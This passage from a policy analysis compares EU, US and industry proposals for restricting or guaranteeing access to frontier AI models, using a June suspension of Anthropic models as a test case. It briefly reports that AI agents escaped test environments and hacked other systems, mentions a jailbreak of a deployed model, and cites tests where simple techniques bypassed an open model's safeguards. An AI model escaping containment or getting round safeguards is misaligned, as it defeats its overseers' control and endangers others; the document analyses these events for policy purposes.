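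1. What makes a model covered? A developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training.
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? De Mooy wanted a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a defined legal power.
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It should get the evidence and reasoning in writing, a specified way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.
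5. What will the public be told, and when? The minimum is yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

De Mooy wrote these questions for the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, but they are equally useful for judging a statute. The June order does badly on them because it had no end date and, Anthropic complained, no specifics.

Release by default is the most debatable of De Mooy's answers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, would also let a developer release a model without penalty if the government's testers miss their deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of that blueprint, points out that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that the testing agency can finish its reviews on time. An understaffed agency would let dangerous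 models through by missing deadlines. The default is reasonable only if officials also have an emergency power that they can use before the review is finished.

### What the European Union can order

The European Union already has a statute. Its AI Act, from 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their high capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Article 88 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the sole power to enforce these duties, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American order. In rising order of severity, the Commission can:

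1. Request information (Article 91). It can demand the documents that providers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). The AI Office can do this itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or other means, including source code. It may do so if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
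3. Require measures (Article 93). It can tell a provider to meet its duties, or to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
4. Restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it (also Article 93).
5. Fine the provider (Article 101) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include refusing information or access and ignoring a required measure.

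The Commission does not have to take every step in order. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can demand withdrawal, which is harsher. Withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect comparable evidence for both demands.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product enforcement rules. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

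The Act does well on coverage and appeal by De Mooy's test. It does worse on time because it sets no maximum length for an evaluation or a withdrawal. It barely addresses who should get access to a model that stays on the market.

The Commission may soon use these powers against the two largest American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing, and Article 2 does exempt research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The first cases may therefore depend on what developers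 do inside their own laboratories, which would be a poor guide to how the Commission would handle a jailbreak of a model already on sale.

### Which models a law should cover

Advanced models are usually identified by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train them. Article 51 of the EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic-risk capabilities. De Mooy notes that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 both used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶.

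A rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each word fragment in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is six times the European threshold but below the American one.

Compute is a useful criterion because developers can calculate it before training starts, which answers De Mooy's first question. But it measures the effort that went into a model rather than the danger the model poses. Better algorithms get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a screen that should come before tests for dangerous capabilities, and wants officials to be able to update the criteria.

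This weakness is already serious. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that applied only above that threshold might not have covered Fable 5.

The main American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes the problem worse. It sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and its July text lets officials raise that number but not lower it. The drafters evidently feared that the law would cover too many harmless models as computing got cheaper, but they made no provision for dangerous models that need less computing. The EU Act handles this better because the Commission can amend the threshold and can also designate a model below it that is as capable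 as models above it.

A threshold based on capability alone would track the danger more closely, but developers would learn late whether a model had crossed it, and the result would depend on how hard the testers tried. Publishing the categories that matter, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided, would give developers some warning while the tests stayed classified. So the objection that thresholds quickly become outdated is a good argument against writing a single number into law, but a much weaker one against a law that uses the number as a first screen and lets officials raise or lower it.

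Even a well-chosen threshold applies to only one model at a time. De Mooy warned that risk increasingly comes from several models that work together and share tools and data, and that current laws largely do not address this.

### What the American proposals would do

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill has the most developed procedure for stopping a model, under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,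 or the release of a weapon in which the model provides help that is not publicly available.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this is a weaker test than the word "imminent" suggests, because the Secretary has to find only that a risk of catastrophe exists now, even if the catastrophe itself isn't close.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.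 Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

Orders can cover only particular people, uses or routes of access, or apply only while a certain safeguard is missing, so they do not have to shut a model down for everyone. They also bind companies that knowingly help the developer evade them, which would presumably include a cloud reseller.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before any release of an advanced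 model.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency power as "targeted" and reserved for a serious and immediate danger.

Companies have proposed laws too. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* alongside a company framework. Under the framework, which Khan compares to aircraft certification, the government would test models and could block or reverse the release of those that fail. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further. It proposed evaluators inside laboratories, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger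 model helps to build the next one.

Between those two essays, Anthropic was circulating a much milder bill in Congress. Politico published the bill in October. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

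OpenAI's blueprint gives the government no power to block a model's release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed.

| Proposal | Who decides? | What triggers a block? | Standard of proof | Time limits | Appeal |
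|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Hearing at the department; court after a final order |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval for release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Unclear | Emergency power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |
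| Amodei, June | Government | Failed safety tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei, November | Government | Risky training | Unclear | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Unclear |
| Bill that Anthropic circulated | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government must show the risk in court | Unclear | A court is involved from the start |
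| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Nothing | None needed | Deadline for CAISI, of unstated length | None needed |

The proposals mostly concern models and developers and contain little about users. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary bar a category of people in an emergency, but it has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy called the list of approved organizations potentially the most consequential feature of the current process, but these proposals do least to answer her third question.

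### June 2026 under different rules

None of these rules was available in June, but the facts of that month are a useful trial for them.

If the EU's enforcement powers had started a few months earlier, the AI Office would first have had to learn of the Fable 5 jailbreak, which Amazon reported to Anthropic and Washington. It could then have demanded Amazon's report from Anthropic, asked for access and run its own tests. If the Commission had proposed a withdrawal on Friday 12 June and allowed the ordinary ten working days for a response, that period would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The Commission could have acted within days, perhaps sooner, by invoking urgency, but it would have had to defend that claim afterwards.

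A European order would have covered the EU market, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans and would not have needed to check anyone's nationality. Article 93 also provides a more formal way to resolve a dispute like the one in June. During talks with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. Anthropic's new classifier and its promises to report misuse could have become such commitments, and outsiders could then have more easily distinguished the conditions from the voluntary promises.

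Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have moved as fast as he did in reality, if Fable 5 was above the compute threshold. The timetable would have run as follows:

- 12 June: Lutnick serves a provisional order. It must describe the risk with "reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order, including any fix that would be enough. He must first give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault and be heard, or explain in writing why the danger is too imminent.
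- 15 June: Four congressional committees must have a copy of the order and its preliminary basis.
- 22 June: Anthropic's last day to ask for a hearing.
- 22 July: The latest date for a decision, if Anthropic asked on the last day.
- 27 July: The order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.

Lutnick would have found the order harder to justify than to issue. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and information that is public elsewhere does not count towards a catastrophic risk. But this exemption applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic would have had to show more than that rival models gave the same answers. Lutnick could also have argued that the jailbreak mattered because it might lead to access to Mythos 5's full abilities.

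The bill would have helped Anthropic mainly by forcing the government to explain itself. Except on constitutional claims, a court could not have reviewed the suspension, because the bill bars review of a provisional order until a final one replaces it, and the real shutdown lasted only nineteen days. The public might have learned little while the models were off, because the Secretary does not have to publish a provisional order, though he would have had to publish his written reasons for rescinding it. The bill therefore does poorly on De Mooy's fourth and fifth questions when a suspension is short, as the real one was.

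Officials could also get around the bill. It would make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter was based on the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, and a future Secretary could cite that risk again and argue that the bill's limit does not apply. The bill also would not protect models below its compute threshold, because it does not define them as "frontier models". Officials could therefore still use export law to restrict some models that the new procedure does not cover.

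The events of June would have gone very differently under OpenAI's blueprint. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 before launch, so a mandatory evaluation might have changed little. After Amazon's discovery, CAISI could have tested the model again and recommended a better classifier, and Anthropic would have decided whether to keep Fable 5 running while it built one. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained, this would have spared users a needless shutdown. But the blueprint offers no way to stop a developer that disagrees, so if the jailbreak was more serious, the government would probably have turned to export law anyway.

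### Delay and capture

The most obvious objection to legislation is that Congress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. By contrast, the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

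Putting a law into practice also takes time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, which Hashim calls its biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act gives a new office 180 days to write several sets of rules, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many other duties, such as licensing auditors and reviewing incident reports. Khan adds that some of the necessary science does not exist, including agreed ways to measure loss of control.

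Although a statute can be slow to pass, the powers it grants can be used quickly. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would start almost immediately, and the one in the FRONTIER Act does not depend on the new office's rules. Congress could therefore pass the emergency power first, with its limits, and give the office longer to develop routine testing. The greater danger is overriding state law before federal rules work, which Khan warned would leave a gap. The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft behind that act was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The three bills on offer in December do not trade away state law for a federal framework.

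The other worry is capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organizations wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government must set binding standards and that companies cannot. Anthropic's leaked bill suggests they had reason to worry. Khan found a subtler form of capture in OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI would develop its measurements with the firms it measures. Khan also called audits and tests a tollbooth for any start-up that reaches the frontier.

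The objection that audit costs keep smaller companies out is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which requires yearly audits only from frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Companies of that size can afford an auditor. It is harder to keep the auditors independent. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would have a reason to be lenient if it wanted to keep its client. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence, but it also protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.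 The SAFE AI Act assigns the assessments to the government.

Large developers can also capture rules that are left to the executive branch. They commented on a draft of the White House's framework, which the public still cannot read. When Congress delegates rules to an agency, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain its choices, as the FRONTIER Act expressly requires. Large companies will write the longest comments, but their smaller rivals and critics can at least read and answer them.

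## The case for access agreements between states

A US statute could limit what American officials do to American developers, but it would give people abroad no say in those officials' decisions. Most of the chips, data and researchers needed for advanced models are in the United States and China. Other countries mostly rent access, and the June order showed that they can lose it overnight. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote in *Access is Not Safety* that Europe's strongest cyber capability comes from a private company, is licensed by a foreign government and is "revocable at that government's discretion".

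An access agreement would give such countries a promise of continued access in return for something the host state or its developers want. The proposals differ in what the two sides exchange and in how well the promise would protect access if the host state ordered another suspension.

### Why access might shrink

In May 2026, before the June order, Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that security and economic limits would soon make access to the best models scarce. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was mainly concerned with middle powers, countries with sizeable economies but no developer at the frontier.

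Leicht expected developers to keep dangerous models from most customers at first for security reasons, and the US government to turn that practice into a rule. American intelligence agencies might want to learn which software flaws a new model can find and exploit them before anyone fixes them. Distillation also gives developers a commercial motive to restrict access. A company cannot recover the cost of training a model if a rival copies the model's abilities within six months, so it will check its customers more strictly, especially foreign ones.

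The economic limit on access is computing power. Another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, so the company wants to sell it everywhere. But every answer from an AI model uses scarce chips, and serving a customer in Lisbon may mean turning away one in Chicago. Leicht did not think falling costs would solve this. Last year's abilities become cheap, but the newest model keeps getting more expensive, and he thought countries competing with each other would need the newest.

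He also predicted that once US officials controlled access for security reasons, they would use it as leverage in other disputes, such as trade talks.

Events since May have partly borne him out. The US government intervened, and in September Anthropic offered its new Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. But Fable 5 went back on sale abroad in July, and Anthropic's scheme for security professionals has no nationality test. So far, foreigners have mainly lost early use of the least restricted models. That loss is still serious in cybersecurity, where a few weeks can decide whether a defender or an attacker finds a flaw first.

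### What Britain and the European Union obtained

Britain had early access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Mythos in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The June order interrupted the institute's tests of the next models.

In September the UK AI Security Institute lost early access again, this time without an order. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration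 had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had always depended on the developers' voluntary cooperation, so Britain could not complain that anyone had broken an agreement.

The European Union waited longer, and accounts conflict on whether it had access in June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Anthropic gave access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June. A Financial Times story in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, said the European Commission had "recently" gained access. But Reuters reported on 16 June that the EU was still seeking it. Most likely, Anthropic agreed to give access in June and did so in September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA could now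 use Mythos 5, three months after the company had agreed to it, but still could not use Mythos 5.1.

The legal bar to giving ENISA the model ended on 30 June, so the order accounts for less than three weeks of that delay. OpenAI gave ENISA access sooner. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

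### A trusted tier for allies

The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian three days after the order. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said that, around the opening dinner, several delegations had raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. These partners could be countries or companies.

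The G7 did not formally propose such a scheme, and its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) does not mention access to models. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, and cybersecurity experts to share more information. Their call for all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a passage about energy and trade.

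French President Emmanuel Macron was more hopeful. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that he expected progress within weeks and thought it was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported his plan for several democracies to start building a platform for cooperation in the coming months.

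As of early December, no government appears to have published an agreement that guarantees allies access to advanced AI models. The US government has its own trusted-partner programme, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that people outside the administration did not understand how it worked. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, but the brief report does not mention access to models.

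A trusted tier would have been workable in June. Lutnick could have added ENISA or a Japanese bank to the list of American institutions that he cleared to use Mythos 5. Members would have to meet security requirements in return for access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, Leicht said he expected the US government to set standards for foreign partners' computer systems, their general security and their ties to China.

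A trusted tier is weak because the host decides who is on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change his list at any time. Britain would surely be on any list of trusted allies, yet in September the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers.

### Bargains on the nuclear model

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar exchange for AI, with advanced chips as the reward.

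Each member state would regulate large training runs on its territory. Over time, developers would have to assess the risks before training, report how they use big data centres, and let independent experts test the finished models. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would check each state's regime. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips.

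Belfield thought chips suited this arrangement even better than nuclear materials do. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The scheme depends on his assumption that progress comes mainly from more computing power, and he conceded that better algorithms would weaken the case. If Anthropic's Jared Kaplan is right that better algorithms have recently been the main source of progress, the case is already weaker. But a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them, so the reward would still be valuable.

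If the host ordered a suspension, members would lose access to any model hosted in the United States but keep the chips they had already imported, much as a reactor can keep running on the fuel in its core. If the bargain offered hosted models instead of chips, members would not have this protection, since a provider can cut off a hosted model within hours. Such a bargain would also be harder to police. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but to find misuse of a hosted model someone has to read what users ask it.

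Belfield's other proposal is a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together at a few heavily protected sites. He argued that such a project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large companies or by one state. Allies would have a say in it, and Washington could hardly call a model foreign-controlled if it led the project. But if the weights stayed in the United States, an American order could still cut the partners off. Unless the project's rules gave them copies of the weights or a vote on suspensions, the partners would gain only more warning than they had in June and more influence over the decision.

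### Data centres in return for access

Leicht prefers that countries bargain directly with developers. A country would offer cheap energy and quick permits for a large data centre, and the developer would guarantee that its market gets the same models as the American one. He thinks a country that can get a gigawatt of capacity running within one or two years has a good basis for a deal.

He distrusts deals with the US government because Washington can tie them to unrelated disputes. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into difficulty in December 2025, he said, when the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks. By contrast, a developer with billions of dollars invested abroad would have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. If the developer broke its promises, the host country could cut off its electricity.

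The interviewer objected that a developer would be powerless against a determined government, as the Fable 5 case seemed to show. Leicht replied that the shutdown was "perfectly compliant with access parity", because Americans had no access either. This is true but not very reassuring, since Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality. HSF Kramer, a law firm, noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify users' nationality next time, the same order could cut off only foreign users, which would break the guarantee.

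Leicht regards these data centre deals as insurance against the milder danger that American firms will have plenty of frontier AI and foreign firms will not. He does not claim that data centres would secure access in a real emergency. He reasons that a government cannot consider a model very dangerous if it allows the model throughout its own market. For restricted models like Mythos, he thinks shared security standards would matter more than data centres.

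Countries could also bargain with other strengths. Chatham House recommends that middle powers offer frontier companies their specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are well placed to do this because the chip industry relies on them.

### Models that members own

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want middle powers to build frontier models together. A small group of countries would pool computing power, energy, researchers and data, share the costs and decisions, and admit more members later. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. Until recently, a project like this needed one very large data centre, and no European site has enough power for one. Distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train the same model together, may remove the need for a single site, though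 nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

Ownership would also give members control over how the model is trained and tested. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to the models that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments. A customer with guaranteed access to such a model still has no influence over its training. They acknowledge that a multinational project would not automatically be safer, but its members could choose to move more slowly.

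An American suspension order would not apply to a model that the project's members had trained themselves and ran on their own servers, but the United States could still withhold the chips for the next one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American rules cover even some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. A member that hosted the only copy of the weights could also cut off the others, so each member would want a copy.

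Several governments have announced plans for more independence, but not all of these plans were responses to the order. The European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty in early June, and at about the same time Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The order made it easier to argue for such plans. In *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, Chan (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order as a reason to "build out and diversify".

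RUSI reported that BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others said they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, but it doubted whether such efforts would bring real independence. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) counts hundreds of billions of dollars going to technological independence across the G7. That figure overstates the amount going to AI models because it includes programmes such as France's PROQCIMA, which is for quantum computers.

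The proposals rest on different assumptions about the host state, the members and the developers:

| Proposal | The host state | The members | The developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted tier for allies | Keeps allies on the list even when it is alarmed | Meet its security standards | Can check which organisations qualify |
| Chips for safeguards | Accepts inspection too, and delivers the chips | Regulate and inspect their own industry | Submit to risk assessments and outside tests |
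| US-led partnership | Shares control of its most valuable technology | Pay, and accept American leadership | Join, or give up frontier training |
| Data centres for access | Listens to its companies' lobbying | Build fast and supply cheap energy | Have spare models to sell and keep their contracts |
| Member-owned project | Keeps selling chips and does not pick members off | Stay together for years and protect the weights | Not needed, though members must hire people as skilled as theirs |

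### Broken promises, leaks and cost

All but the last of these arrangements depend on the host keeping a promise, and the host is most likely to break it in the kind of emergency that members fear. A treaty might not prevent a breach, but it could make one slower and harder by requiring notice, written reasons, and a period in which hospitals and other defenders in allied countries keep access. Congress could put the same protections in a statute, which would bind officials more firmly than a diplomatic statement.

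Developers can also make their own promises. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. In June, however, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. An agreement would also have to cover informal requests, since a request alone was enough to keep new models from Britain's testers in September.

Sharing access more widely also creates more ways for it to leak. The telecoms company whose suspected ties to China alarmed American officials came from South Korea, a US ally. That case strongly supports vetting organisations one by one instead of admitting whole countries. It is less persuasive as an argument against hosted access, because the provider can log what a partner does and cut it off. Leaked weights are a much bigger danger, so the proposals that give members the most independence are also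 the riskiest. Copies of the weights in a dozen countries would need at least the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met that level.

The objection to independent models is their cost. Leicht estimates that a project able to match the best American models would take about $500 billion over four years. Each year, that would be well under 1% of the combined economic output of Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and he agrees that they could afford it. But he doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a project that has no clear customers and that Washington might pressure its members to abandon. Europe also starts far behind, with about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI.

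Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would start with a few countries and expand as the institutions mature, whereas Leicht thinks only the largest possible coalition would have enough money and influence to survive. He thinks aiming to stay a few months behind the frontier would save little. Members who did all the research themselves would pay almost as much for a worse model, and copying the leaders would require the access they were afraid of losing.

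For most countries, bargaining for access to frontier AI and becoming good at using it is cheaper than building models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, suggests that middle powers pool their control over parts of the supply chain and demand access together. The United States could try to split that coalition by offering its members separate deals, but it could do the same to a joint model project, whose members would by then have spent far more.

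## The case against restricting access

The proposals so far all accept that somebody should restrict advanced models, and disagree mainly about who. Some critics of the June order presume instead that access should stay open unless officials can show a specific harm that a restriction would prevent.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can trace a machine by its serial number, inspect the warehouse that stores it and visit the buyer. A hosted model has no serial number or warehouse, and its provider has only the user's email address, internet address and registration form, which did not ask for nationality. A virtual private network (VPN) easily disguises a user's location, and nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

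This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it doesn't show that hosted models can't be controlled. Every request passes through the provider's servers, which are also a chokepoint, and Anthropic used them to cut off everyone within hours. R Street called compliance with the order's deemed-export rule "completely impossible". Two weeks later, Lutnick gave Anthropic a version it could follow for Mythos 5, which listed employers instead of nationalities.

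### Who loses access first

Alex Stamos, once Facebook's chief security officer, led the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which security professionals sent to Lutnick and Cairncross two days after the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening, among them the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and SC Media later reported more than 100. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly in future. Any regulation, they wrote, should:

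- rest on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia;
- come from a democratic rule-making process;
- involve fair and transparent enforcement, with time to fix faults;
- go no further than public safety requires.

The signatories' main complaint was that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital obeys a restriction at once, but a criminal can get around it with a stolen account or another model. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Stamos told Axios that the White House seemed to be alarmed by the ability to write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates a vulnerability. Attackers can use it as a blueprint, but security teams use it to understand what they have to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

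The letter says that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the behaviour in Amazon's report, but also that the order took "the best models" away from defenders. These claims are in tension, because defenders can also use any substitute that is good enough for attackers, and if Fable 5 was much better than the substitutes, attackers lost something too.

The signatories can partly answer this. Defenders use a model for far more than the behaviour Amazon reported, and many companies would probably not let their staff switch to a Chinese model overnight. But some can switch. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. The nineteen-day shutdown therefore probably did real but limited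 harm to defenders.

### The argument from substitutes

If an unrestricted model can do the same work, a restriction sends users to that model without removing the capability. It may even make misuse harder to stop, because the provider's logs and classifiers no longer cover a user who switches to an open-weight model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the safeguards of one such model, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that comparison, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also met little resistance when it tested two other Chinese open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*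 reports that the substitutes are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

RUSI warned that restrictions may also push other governments towards open models, many of them Chinese. It noted that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Most researchers measure the gap by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the gap in days, and a separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, pools 17 benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only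 hacking and uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. AISI runs its own tests, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Overall ability | Leading open models | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
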